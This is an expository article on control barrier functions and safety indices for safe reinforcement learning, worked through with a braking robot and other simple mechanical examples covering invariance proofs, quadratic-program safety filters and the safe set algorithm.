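# Control barrier functions and safety indices in reinforcement learning

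## Safety at every step and invariant sets

A control barrier function assigns a number to each state of a machine, such as a robot's position and speed. The number measures how much room the machine has before it breaks a rule like "never come within half a metre of a person". Engineers use it to turn the rule, which concerns the whole future, into a condition on the present action. If every action meets the condition, a machine that starts with room to spare never breaks the rule. A safety index does the same job with the opposite sign. Both ideas come from control theory, the branch of engineering that designs feedback for vehicles, robots and other moving systems. Researchers later applied them to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and the trials can do damage. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier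 Functions*, date most of that work to 2017 and later.

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. At time step t, the learner takes an action uₜ in state xₜ, and the environment produces a reward and the next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. In this set-up, a crash only reduces the return, so enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it.

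### Limits on the average and limits at every step

The usual remedy puts a cost next to the reward, say c = 1 for each step in which the robot is too close to something and c = 0 otherwise. The designer then admits only those policies whose expected total cost stays within a budget b:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ, uₜ) ] ≤ b

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and explain why this one is so popular. The cost sum has the same mathematical form as the return, so an algorithm can add the two together with a multiplier, which is the basis of Lagrangian methods. A stricter formulation drops the average altogether:

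c(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ w for every t, with probability 1

For example, suppose a crash has cost 1 and ends the episode, and the budget b is 0.05. A policy that crashes in 2 episodes out of 100 has an expected cost of at most 0.02, so it meets the budget, but it fails the second formulation with w = 0 because those two episodes contain a forbidden state. Discounting widens the gap between the two formulations. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 400 counts for 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.018, so a policy that crashed at step 400 of every episode would still meet the budget.

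The average limit still bounds the risk of a violation, because the probability of visiting a forbidden state at least once cannot exceed the expected number of visits (an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the formulations). Without discounting, a budget of 0.05 visits therefore caps the chance of any violation at 5 percent. A budget of zero would force the cost to zero with probability 1, since costs cannot be negative. However, a learner estimates the average from sampled episodes. A policy that crashes in 1 percent of episodes has roughly a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 in a row without a crash, and its estimated crash rate would then be zero.

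The right formulation depends on the kind of harm. Wear on a motor adds up, so a limit on the total suits it well. Other harms can't be undone once they happen. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass is on a stable surface. The paper observes that most early work relied on cumulative or probabilistic limits. It also separates policies that respect a limit at every step once training is over from policies that respect it throughout training. Barrier functions are used mainly for the second, which the paper says requires a good deal of prior knowledge about the environment and narrows the range of behaviour the policy can explore.

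The vocabulary for safety constraints varies between papers. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint soft if it only encourages safe behaviour and hard if the method actively enforces it during training, with probabilistic constraints in between. A state-wise constraint need not be hard. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), the limit applies to each step, but only in expectation.

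### The braking robot

A requirement on every state raises a difficulty that an average limit hides, and a very simple machine is enough to show it. A robot drives straight at a fixed obstacle. Let d be its distance from the obstacle and v its speed towards it, so that the state is x = (d, v). Its top speed is 2 m/s, its strongest braking is 4 m/s², and it does not reverse. The action u is its acceleration. With a dot for the rate of change over time, the dynamics are

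ḋ = −v, v̇ = u, with u ≥ −4

and the user's rule is that d must never fall below 0.5 m. The safe set contains every state that this rule allows, so here it contains every state with d ≥ 0.5, whatever the speed.

Under full braking, the robot needs v/4 seconds and v²/(2 · 4) = v²/8 metres to stop. From its full speed of 2 m/s, that is 0.5 seconds and 0.5 m. At d = 0.8 m and full speed, the robot is inside the safe set and its cost is zero, but it is only 0.3 m from the 0.5 m line and needs 0.5 m to stop. Even if it immediately brakes fully, it crosses the line about 0.18 seconds later at nearly 1.3 m/s and comes to rest 0.3 m from the obstacle. Such a state is doomed, meaning that the rule allows it now but no admissible sequence of actions avoids a later violation. At full speed, the smallest safe distance is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 m.

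Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a controller should protect only part of the safe set, because if the rule constrains only positions, the safe set includes vehicles that are moving too fast to stop.

One might try to fix the problem by raising the minimum distance to 1.0 m. That only moves the line. A robot at 1.0 m and 2 m/s would overshoot the new line exactly as it overshot the old one, although it would still respect the original rule. A boundary that the robot can actually hold has to depend on speed:

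d ≥ 0.5 + v²/8

The states that satisfy this inequality form a control invariant set, which means that from each of them some sequence of admissible actions keeps the system in the set forever. A set is forward invariant under a particular controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it when that controller chooses the actions. The set above is forward invariant under a controller that brakes in time, but not under one that keeps accelerating.

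This set is also the largest control invariant set, since from every allowed state outside it the robot cannot avoid eventually violating the constraint. Between 0.5 and 1.0 m from the obstacle, those states make up a third of all combinations of distance and speed. A designer may prefer a smaller control invariant set. If the robot should never brake harder than 2 m/s², for example because it carries a tray of drinks, the set becomes d ≥ 0.5 + v²/4 and the robot needs 1.5 m at full speed. The set of all allowed states with v = 0 is also control invariant, but a robot confined to it never moves.

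Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe a general way to find the largest such set, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. For each state it computes the worst margin that the system will ever reach if it acts as well as possible from then on. For the braking robot, with the margin d − 0.5, this value is d − 0.5 − v²/8. At 0.8 m and full speed it equals −0.2 m: the best that the robot can manage is to end up 0.2 m too close. A negative value in an allowed state marks it as doomed. Few machines have a value that fits on one line, and Wang and colleagues recommend the numerical version of the method for systems whose state has few dimensions. (They call the allowed states the constraint set and keep "safe set" for a part of it that the system can hold, so the same two words can mean different things in different papers.)

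### Nagumo's boundary condition

Checking control invariance directly from the definition would require searching all possible futures from every state in the set. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo found conditions that avoid this search. His paper, available in English as *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024), covers differential equations without control input. Later work extended the conditions to systems with actions.

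In words, a system can stay in a set if, at each point of the set's boundary, at least one admissible action makes it move inwards or along the edge. To write this as a formula, describe the set by a function h that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside, and let the dynamics be ẋ = f(x, u). The set {x : h(x) ≥ 0} is control invariant if and only if

for every x with h(x) = 0 there is an admissible u such that ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ 0

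Here ∇h is the gradient of h, the vector pointing in the direction in which h rises fastest. Its dot product with the velocity f is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Instead of checking infinitely long trajectories, we can therefore check this instantaneous rate, and only at the edge of the set.

The braking robot shows the condition at work. First take the user's rule itself, h = d − 0.5. Then ḣ = −v, which is negative whenever the robot is moving towards the obstacle. The action u does not appear at all, so at the 0.5 m line no amount of braking can make ḣ non-negative at once. The condition fails, and the safe set is not control invariant. Now take h = d − 0.5 − v²/8. The rate of change becomes

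ḣ = −v − (v/4)u

and full braking, u = −4, makes it exactly zero. A robot at rest can simply stay at rest. The condition holds, but with nothing left over, since for a moving robot at the boundary any softer braking gives ḣ < 0.

The theorem requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. A point moving with ẋ = −1 leaves the region x ≥ 0, but if h = x³ describes that region, then ḣ = −3x² is zero at the boundary and the test passes. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Barrier Functions* that an earlier statement of their main theorem omitted this requirement, although its proof depends on it. The case where ḣ = 0 on the boundary also needs care. In Menner and Lavretsky's translation, one of Nagumo's theorems requires a strict inequality, so that motion on the boundary points inwards, and another instead bounds how abruptly f may vary near the set. Without some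 such bound, an equation can have two solutions that start at the same boundary point, one staying on the boundary and the other leaving the set.

For practical control, the more serious limitation is that the condition applies only at the boundary. A robot can approach the boundary at full speed and still satisfy the condition if it brakes at exactly the right moment and its brakes match the model exactly.

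### Two signs and two traditions

Ames and colleagues describe the protected set by h ≥ 0, where larger values mean a wider safety margin. In the literature on safety indices, φ ≤ 0 means safe and larger values mean more danger. Setting φ = −h converts one convention to the other and reverses every inequality.

| | Barrier convention | Safety-index convention |
|---|---|---|
| Inside or on the edge | h ≥ 0 | φ ≤ 0 |
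| Condition at the edge | ḣ ≥ 0 | φ̇ ≤ 0 |
| Several obstacles at once | smallest h | largest φ |
| Robot at 0.8 m and 2 m/s | h = −0.2 | φ = 0.2 |

The last row uses h = d − 0.5 − v²/8. Zhao and colleagues write the user's rule alone as φ₀ = d_min − d. For the same robot, φ₀ is −0.3, so the state is allowed.

The letter h does not indicate which sign means safe. Kushwaha and Biron write barrier functions with h ≤ 0 as safe, and so does *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020). In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), h(x) ≤ 0 is only the user's constraint, with no claim that the system can keep satisfying it.

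The term "barrier" comes from optimisation, where barrier functions keep a search away from undesirable regions. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) used it for a method of proving that a given system is safe. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most zero on all starting states, positive on all unsafe states, and not increasing along the system's motion wherever B = 0. B therefore stays at or below zero along every trajectory from a starting state, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The method checks a system whose behaviour is already fixed apart from disturbances, so there is no action to choose.

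The safe set algorithm, which uses a safety index, came instead from work on robots that operate beside people. Liu and Tomizuka published it in 2014, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview* traces it to Changliu Liu's doctoral research. In *Robot Safe Interaction System* (2018), it forms the fast, short-term layer below a slower planner that handles efficiency. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, later treated the safe set algorithm and the barrier method as members of one family. They found that the two differ mostly in timing, since the safe set algorithm intervenes only once φ has reached zero, while the barrier method can intervene earlier and more gently.

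Control barrier functions extended certificates to systems with actions. According to Ames and colleagues' history, the first definition under that name in effect required that an action with ḣ ≥ 0 exist, and they judge such conditions stronger than necessary. If a controller enforces ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, the margin can never shrink, and the braking robot would have to brake at full force from ten metres away. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced the version now in use in 2014. It lets h fall, but limits how fast it can fall more tightly as the system nears the boundary.

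## The control barrier function condition

The 2014 definition applies to control-affine dynamics, which are linear in the action:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, with u in U

Here f is the rate of change of the state when the action is zero, g gives the effect of the action on that rate, and U is the set of admissible actions. Many vehicles and robots fit this form because their accelerations change in proportion to the forces and torques applied. For the braking robot, f = (−v, 0), g = (0, 1) and U contains every u ≥ −4.

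Along a trajectory, h changes at the rate ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u). A continuously differentiable function h is a control barrier function if

for every x there is a u in U such that ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

This inequality is the barrier condition. The safe action set at a state consists of the admissible actions that satisfy it. Ames and colleagues require this set to be nonempty at every state in a region that contains the protected set {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, while other definitions require this only at states in the protected set.

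The function α limits how fast the margin h may shrink, depending on its current value. It must be an extended class-K function, meaning it is defined for all real numbers, equals zero at zero and strictly increases. The usual choice is α(h) = ah with a constant a > 0. On the boundary, α(h) is zero and the condition becomes Nagumo's ḣ ≥ 0. Further inside the set, α(h) is larger, so h may fall faster. Outside the set, α(h) is negative, so h must increase.

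### The effect of α on the braking robot

With h = d − 0.5 − v²/8, the condition is −v − (v/4)u ≥ −α(h). For a moving robot, we can solve it for the acceleration:

u ≤ 4α(h)/v − 4

At d = 1.5 m and v = 2 m/s, h is 0.5. If α(h) = h, the right-hand side is 4 · 0.5/2 − 4 = −3, so the robot must brake at 3 m/s² or harder. With α(h) = 2h, it must brake at 2 m/s² or harder. With α(h) = 4h, the right-hand side is 0, so the robot may hold its speed for the moment but may not accelerate.

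The margin may shrink at a rate of at most a times its current size, so the slope a has the unit "per second". Suppose a policy always proposes to keep the robot's speed, and a controller changes this proposal only as far as the condition requires. A robot approaching at 2 m/s then starts to brake when ah falls to 2, at a distance of 1.0 + 2/a metres. Solving the equations of motion numerically gives the hardest braking on the rest of the approach.

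| α(h) | Braking starts at | Hardest braking | Acceleration limit at 1.5 m and 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 3.0 m | about 1.3 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 2h | 2.0 m | about 2.0 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| 4h | 1.5 m | about 3.0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |

As a grows, the robot brakes later and harder, and its behaviour approaches full braking from 1.0 m. Under α(h) = h, the robot would normally have slowed down long before 1.5 m, so the limit of −3 matters only if, for example, the obstacle appears late. All three choices protect the same set, but they differ in how much margin the robot has left if its brakes respond late or its model is slightly wrong.

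### Proof of invariance

The theorem by Ames and colleagues assumes that a controller u = k(x) always picks an action from the safe action set and that k is locally Lipschitz continuous. This means that near any given state, the action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state. If f and g are also locally Lipschitz continuous, the system has exactly one trajectory from each starting state, at least for some time.

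Let y(t) = h(x(t)) be the margin along that trajectory, with y(0) ≥ 0. By the chain rule and the barrier condition, ẏ ≥ −α(y). Let z start at the same value as y and shrink as fast as the condition permits, so that ż = −α(z). As z gets smaller, it falls more slowly, and it stops at zero because α(0) = 0. It therefore never becomes negative, provided α is not too steep at zero (any linear α qualifies). Since y starts level with z and never falls faster than z does at the same value, y(t) ≥ z(t) ≥ 0 by the comparison lemma. So h stays non-negative and the system stays in the protected set.

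For α(h) = ah the argument fits on one line. The derivative of e^(at)·y is e^(at)·(ẏ + ay), which the condition makes non-negative, so e^(at)·y never decreases and

h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−at) · h(x(0))

With a = 2, a robot that has a margin of 0.5 now still has at least 0.07 one second later.

The comparison argument also uses the condition outside the protected set, because it has to rule out a trajectory that has just crossed the boundary. Ames and colleagues point out that if safe actions exist there, a system pushed out of the set by noise or a modelling error returns towards it. The braking robot lacks this protection because, for h < 0, the formula above gives an acceleration limit below −4 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver.

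If the condition holds only inside the set, the proof has to rely on Nagumo's theorem, and it needs both the nonzero gradient on the boundary and the Lipschitz controller. When the robot is at rest at exactly 0.5 m, v = 0 and the condition reduces to 0 ≥ 0, so it permits any acceleration. At every positive speed on the boundary, it requires full braking. A controller could brake fully in those moving states but accelerate in the resting state and in the states just beyond it. This controller would meet the condition everywhere in the protected set and still drive the robot out of it. The theorem excludes it because its output jumps from −4 to a positive number between neighbouring states.

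Ames and colleagues also show a converse. If a protected set is closed and bounded, h has a nonzero gradient on its boundary, and some controller makes the set forward invariant, then h meets the definition on that set for some α. Requiring a control barrier function therefore excludes no such set, though the theorem does not help with finding h.

### The barrier filter

A policy trained only for reward will sometimes propose an action outside the safe action set. A barrier filter replaces the proposal u₀ by the nearest action that meets the condition:

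minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² over u, subject to ∇h · (f + gu) ≥ −α(h)

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The constraint is linear in u because the state is fixed when we choose it, so f, g and ∇h are constants. Computers solve small quadratic programs quickly, and with one constraint and no limits on u, we can solve this one by hand.

Let η = ∇h · (f + gu₀) + α(h), the amount by which the proposal meets the condition, and let b = gᵀ∇h, the vector that tells how strongly each component of the action raises ḣ. If η ≥ 0, the filter leaves the proposal alone. If η < 0, it has to add a correction w with b · w ≥ −η. Any part of w at right angles to b makes the correction longer without helping, so the shortest correction points along b and is just long enough to turn the inequality into an equality:

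u = u₀ + max(0, −η/‖b‖²) · b

For the robot at 1.5 m and 2 m/s with α(h) = 2h, suppose the policy proposes u₀ = 0. Then η = −2 + 1 = −1 and b = −v/4 = −0.5. The factor is 1/0.25 = 4, so the filtered action is 4 · (−0.5) = −2 m/s², the same limit as before. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this closed form to train policies for a humanoid robot because it avoids solving an optimisation problem at every simulated step.

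The formula divides by ‖b‖², so it fails where b = 0. There the action has no influence on ḣ, so either every action meets the condition or none does. Without limits on u, checking a candidate barrier therefore only requires checking that ∇h · f ≥ −α(h) wherever b = 0. Near those states b is small, and correcting a violation can require a very large change to the action. The filtered action could then change too abruptly from state to state for the invariance theorem to apply. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) therefore derived conditions under which a quadratic-program controller is Lipschitz continuous, in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that the filter above is Lipschitz continuous if every state in the protected set has an action that meets the condition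 strictly.

### Action limits and several constraints

Limits such as |u₁| ≤ 1 are additional linear constraints in the quadratic program. Applying the closed form without them and then clipping the result to the limits can violate the barrier condition. For example, consider a machine with two motors, each limited to between −1 and 1, and the barrier condition u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1.5. For the proposal (0.9, −0.5), the closed form gives (1.45, 0.05). Clipping the first value to 1 leaves a sum of 1.05, which violates the condition. The quadratic program with the limits included returns (1, 0.5), which satisfies it. If the condition were u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2.5, no action within the limits would satisfy it, and the program would have no solution. Choosing h so that a solution always exists is a separate design problem.

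Several obstacles bring one inequality each. A car that has to brake for the vehicle ahead and must not brake too hard for the one behind may face u ≤ −1 and u ≥ 0.5 at the same moment. Each condition has a solution, but the two together have none. A designer can also merge the barriers into one. The smallest of h₁, …, h_M describes the common protected set, but it has kinks where one obstacle takes over from another. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, use a smooth version instead:

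h̃ = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(−βhⱼ)

The merged value h̃ never exceeds the smallest hⱼ and is at most (log M)/β below it, so the merged set lies inside the true one. With ten constraints and β = 5, the gap is at most 0.46 in the units of h. Merging restores the closed form, but h̃ is only a candidate barrier until someone checks that it leaves a safe action available everywhere.

### Rules about position

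The user's rule alone, h = d − 0.5, already failed Nagumo's test, because ḣ = −v does not depend on the action. With α(h) = ah the barrier condition becomes

v ≤ a(d − 0.5)

At 1.5 m and 2 m/s with a = 1, the condition is 2 ≤ 1, which no action can change. With a = 2 it is 2 ≤ 2, so the filter accepts every action, including full acceleration, and an instant later the condition fails. The action first appears in the second derivative, ḧ = −u, so the candidate has relative degree two, as do most position rules for machines driven by forces. By contrast, h = d − 0.5 − v²/8 has relative degree one as long as the robot moves.

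High-order barrier functions build the missing dependence on speed step by step. Starting from ψ₀ = h, one defines

ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + α₁(ψ₀), ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + α₂(ψ₁), and so on

until the action appears, and then requires the last function to be non-negative. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) introduced this general form. The older exponential barrier functions are the special case with linear αᵢ. For the robot, with α₁(s) = p₁s and α₂(s) = p₂s,

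ψ₁ = p₁(d − 0.5) − v

ψ₂ = −u − p₁v + p₂ψ₁ ≥ 0

The proof uses the comparison argument twice. If ψ₂ ≥ 0 at all times, then ψ̇₁ ≥ −p₂ψ₁, so ψ₁ stays non-negative if it starts that way. Then ψ̇₀ ≥ −p₁ψ₀, so the same is true of ψ₀. The constraint is still linear in the action, so a quadratic program can still enforce it. But as *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes, the guarantee covers only states where all the earlier functions in the chain are non-negative. Here that means d ≥ 0.5 and v ≤ p₁(d − 0.5), a speed limit proportional to the remaining distance.

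The starting state therefore restricts the constants. At 1.5 m and 2 m/s, ψ₁ is non-negative only if p₁ ≥ 2. Ames and colleagues give the general rule for exponential barriers and apply it to a simulated two-legged robot walking on stepping stones. Two barriers of relative degree two keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, and the circles are placed so that the foot must land on the next stone.

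None of this accounts for how hard the robot can brake. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* identifies the neglect of input limits as the main limitation of high-order barriers. The robot's condition is tightest where ψ₁ = 0, where it becomes u ≤ −p₁v. At 2 m/s the robot can brake that hard only if p₁ ≤ 2. With p₁ = p₂ = 4, a robot at 1.2 m and 2 m/s would have to brake at 4.8 m/s², which is beyond its limit, so its safe action set is empty even though full braking would stop it 0.2 m before the line. With p₁ = 2 a safe action always exists, but the robot must keep 1.5 m away at full speed instead of 1.0 m. At 1.5 m and 2 m/s this barrier requires full braking, while the barrier based on braking distance, with α(h) = 4h, lets the robot hold its speed. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids high-order constructions by deriving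 the barrier from a backup manoeuvre that already respects the limits.

High-order barriers can fail even with unlimited actions. Consider a cart with position q, speed v and acceleration u that must stay within 1 m of the centre of its track, with h = 1 − q². Then ḧ = −2v² − 2qu, so the acceleration has no effect on ḧ at the centre, where q = 0. If both constants are 2, the condition there is 4 − 2v² ≥ 0, which fails above 1.4 m/s for every acceleration. The choice of h causes this failure, since a strong enough motor could stop the cart within a metre from any speed. *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* reports that constraints whose relative degree holds only in a weak sense are often not valid high-order barriers, and *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) constructs a system for which no candidate satisfies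 the definition while keeping the output within its margin. The cart's problem can be avoided by using two barriers, 1 − q and 1 + q, which have relative degree two everywhere. With linear αᵢ, there is always a range of accelerations that satisfies both conditions.

### Getting stuck, circling and running away

The barrier condition keeps a system out of unsafe states but does not require it to reach a goal, so a robot that never moves can satisfy it. A common solution is to include both aims in the quadratic program, as *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* does for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The program adds a second inequality that requires a suitable measure of the distance to the goal to shrink, and it allows violations of this inequality with a penalty. When the two aims conflict, the vehicle makes less progress toward the goal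 so that it still satisfies the barrier condition.

A filter can also stop a policy from reaching a goal that it would have reached unfiltered. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* reported in 2020 that the filtered system can come to rest away from its goal and return there after small disturbances. Mestres and colleagues work out where this can happen. While the filter is correcting an action, it makes ḣ equal to −α(h). In a system at rest ḣ is zero, so α(h) and therefore h must be zero. Unwanted resting points thus lie only on the boundary of the protected set, where the correction exactly cancels the motion the policy would produce. Changing α does not move these points, and neither does describing the same set by a different h.

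A point robot in the plane can get stuck in such a trap. It controls its velocity directly, and a disc of radius 1 m centred at (2, 0) lies between it and its goal at the origin. The policy proposes the velocity (−k₁x₁, −k₂x₂). At (3, 0), on the far side of the disc, this velocity points straight at the obstacle, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. If the robot is then displaced along the edge of the disc by a small angle θ, the filter removes only the inward part of the velocity. Because the edge curves, the policy's forward motion carries the robot further round at a speed of 3k₁θ, while its sideways motion pulls the robot back towards the axis at k₂θ. If the two gains are equal, the robot moves around the disc and reaches the goal. If k₂ is more than three times k₁, it slides back to (3, 0) and stays there.

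In the plane, every filtered policy has at least one such point when there is a single bounded obstacle. Mestres and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions that exclude degenerate cases, that the number of these points is odd and that unstable ones outnumber stable ones by exactly one. At best there is one unstable point, which stops only trajectories that arrive along an exceptional path. If the protected set is instead bounded and connected, the number is even and may be zero. They also describe a nonconvex obstacle that produces a stable trap for every stabilising policy.

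Filtered systems can also cycle forever. In a three-dimensional example by Mestres and colleagues, the unfiltered motion spirals towards the origin, and a ball of radius 1 blocks the path. With the filter on, one trajectory keeps circling on the far surface of the ball. In two dimensions, a linear α with a large enough slope rules out such cycles.

The third kind of failure is a trajectory that grows without bound. Take ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ and ẋ₂ = u, with the rule x₂ ≥ −1. If x₁ starts above 1, then ẋ₁ ≥ x₁ − 1 > 0, so x₁ grows without bound under every controller that satisfies the rule. Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer independent actions than state variables has some half-space rule with this effect. But if the boundary of the protected set is bounded, trajectories that start in a chosen bounded region stay bounded when α is linear with a steep enough slope.

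Chen and colleagues try to reduce these problems by tuning the policy and the filter together. They keep h fixed and adjust the gains of the policy, the slope of α, and a weighting matrix that sets how heavily the filter penalizes changes to each component of the action. In each round they simulate the filtered system from 512 random starting states, compute a loss that grows with the distance from the goal, both along the way and at the end, and take a gradient step to lower it. They prove that, for small enough steps and a suitable starting policy, every intermediate policy would still reach the goal if there were no obstacles.

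Chen and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a point robot in the plane. In a disc-shaped protected set, the initial controller had two unwanted resting points, one of them stable, and after training none was visible. With one round obstacle, training removed the stable resting point, and the trajectories suggested that one unstable point remained. In a walled area with five elliptical obstacles, the initial controller had three stable resting points and one unstable one. After training, only unstable ones remained, and all sampled trajectories reached the goal. The removal of stable resting points was observed in these simulations but not proved, since the proof covers only the policy without the filter and the convergence of the tuning procedure. The proof is also limited to linear systems with linear policies, which excludes a neural network policy on a walking robot, for example.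 Chen and colleagues leave nonlinear systems and policies to future work.

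## The safe set algorithm and the safety index

High-order barriers add speed to a constraint on position by differentiating the constraint one step at a time. Liu and Tomizuka's safe set algorithm instead combines position and speed in a single weighted sum, the safety index, which is higher when the situation is more dangerous. Once no safety margin remains, the algorithm requires the index to fall at a fixed rate or faster.

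### From the user's rule to an index

The construction starts from the user's rule φ₀, which is 0.5 − d for the braking robot. The designer then adds time derivatives of φ₀ with weights k₁ to kₘ:

φ = φ₀* + k₁φ̇₀ + k₂φ̈₀ + … + kₘφ₀⁽ᵐ⁾

Zhao and colleagues list three requirements for this sum. One is that its highest derivative must have relative degree one, so that differentiating φ once more brings in the action. For the braking robot, φ̇₀ = v and v̇ = u, so one derivative is enough and φ = 0.5 − d + kv. A machine whose action is jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, needs two derivatives. Liu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm*, adapted the method to industrial arms with limits on jerk.

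The weights must also make all roots of 1 + k₁s + … + kₘsᵐ = 0 negative real numbers. With one derivative, the root is −1/k, so any positive k works. With two, the requirement prevents overshoot. For example, a machine might be 1 m short of the line, momentarily at rest but accelerating towards it at 1 m/s², with a controller that holds φ at exactly zero from then on. If k₁ = k₂ = 1, the roots are complex and the machine goes 0.16 m past the line before coming back. If k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, both roots are −1 and the machine approaches the line without crossing it.

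The designer may also replace φ₀ in the first term with another function φ₀*, as long as both describe the same set of allowed states. This changes how steeply φ rises near the boundary without changing the user's rule.

### The switching rule

While the system runs, the algorithm applies one condition:

φ̇(x, u) ≤ −η whenever φ(x) ≥ 0

Here η is a positive constant that sets the slowest acceptable rate of recovery. When φ is below zero, no condition applies. As in a barrier filter, the program picks the admissible action nearest to the policy's action.

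Liu (2017), in *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions*, writes the condition for control-affine dynamics as L·u ≤ S, where the vector L measures how strongly each component of the action changes φ̇. S is −η minus the sum of the change in φ caused by the person's predicted movement, the change caused by the robot's own momentum, and a constant allowance for prediction errors. In one simulated run, a person walked quickly towards a two-jointed arm that had almost reached its goal, and the arm backed away. In another, the person suddenly turned away from all of the predictor's candidate goals, and the arm still avoided the person. The two runs illustrate the method but don't measure how often it would fail.

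The inequality L·u ≤ S describes a half-space of actions. If L is not zero and the action has no limits, some action always satisfies the inequality, however large that action has to be. The original result assumes this. Real brakes and motors have limits and may not be able to produce any action in the half-space, so the designer has to choose the weights carefully. Weights that work can also stop working when the machine changes. *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that picks up a package of unknown weight.

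Where L is zero, even an unlimited action has no effect on φ̇. Liu's conditions on φ exclude such states, but a robot arm can reach one. If the arm is fully stretched and a person stands straight ahead of its tip, no joint acceleration can pull the tip back along that line, so L is zero.

### The set that the rule protects

Keeping φ at or below zero is not enough to enforce the user's rule. Suppose a robot that can reverse is 0.4 m from the obstacle and backing away at 0.4 m/s. The robot is 0.1 m too close, but with k = 0.5 its retreat speed makes φ negative: φ = 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.1. The protected set is therefore the intersection of φ ≤ 0 and φ₀ ≤ 0. A system that starts in this set stays there as long as φ ≤ 0, because then φ̇₀ ≤ −φ₀/k, and by the comparison argument φ₀ never rises above zero.

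Zhao and colleagues report the 2014 invariance result for this intersection and for any number of derivatives. But Chen, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space*, point out that the original proof relied on an unjustified assumption about which states the system can reach. Their own proof splits the index into steps, φ₁ = φ₀ + a₁φ̇₀, φ₂ = φ₁ + a₂φ̇₁ and so on, and requires each function to be non-positive at the start. Apart from signs and scaling, these functions form the chain that defines a high-order barrier.

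The two descriptions of the protected set agree when the index uses one derivative but differ when it uses two, in which case the smaller set is the right one. Let a₁ = a₂ = 1, so that φ = φ₀ + 2φ̇₀ + φ̈₀, and suppose a machine is 0.1 m short of the line, approaching at 1 m/s and slowing down at 1.9 m/s². Then φ₀ = −0.1 and φ = −0.1 + 2 − 1.9 = 0, so the state lies in the intersection. But if the controller holds φ at zero, the machine still crosses the line after about 0.11 seconds and gets 0.3 m past it. The smaller set excludes the starting state because the intermediate function is positive there, with φ₁ = −0.1 + 1 = 0.9.

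Chen and colleagues also state that a system starting outside the protected set reaches it in finite time. This holds for φ, which falls by at least η per second, so with η = 0.5 it gets from 0.2 to zero within 0.4 seconds. Their claim does not follow for φ₀, because the inequality φ̇₀ ≤ −φ₀/k allows an intrusion of 0.1 m to shrink by the same factor every second without ever reaching zero. Adding a positive constant to φ would fix this, because φ₀ would then have to fall at a rate of at least that constant divided by k. In their simulations of a wheeled robot, every run reached the protected set and stayed there.

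### The collision index term by term

For collision avoidance, Zhao and colleagues use an index with one derivative:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ

The exponent n belongs to the distance and has nothing to do with the number of derivatives.

The reshaped first term, d_minⁿ − dⁿ, is zero at d = d_min for every positive n, so the user's rule doesn't change. A larger n makes φ respond more strongly to distance when the obstacle is far away. Wei and Liu use n = 2, as does Liu's thesis.

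The term −kḋ accounts for speed. When the robot approaches at speed v, ḋ = −v, so the term adds kv to φ. With n = 1, k is a time in seconds, and φ ≤ 0 becomes d ≥ d_min + σ + kv. Drivers who keep a two-second gap to the car ahead follow a rule of this form.

The constant σ is a margin that applies at every speed. With n = 1 and σ = 0.1, the boundary moves out by 0.1 m. Liu sets the corresponding constant to the sampling time multiplied by the sum of η and the allowance for prediction error, because the robot and the person both keep moving between measurements.

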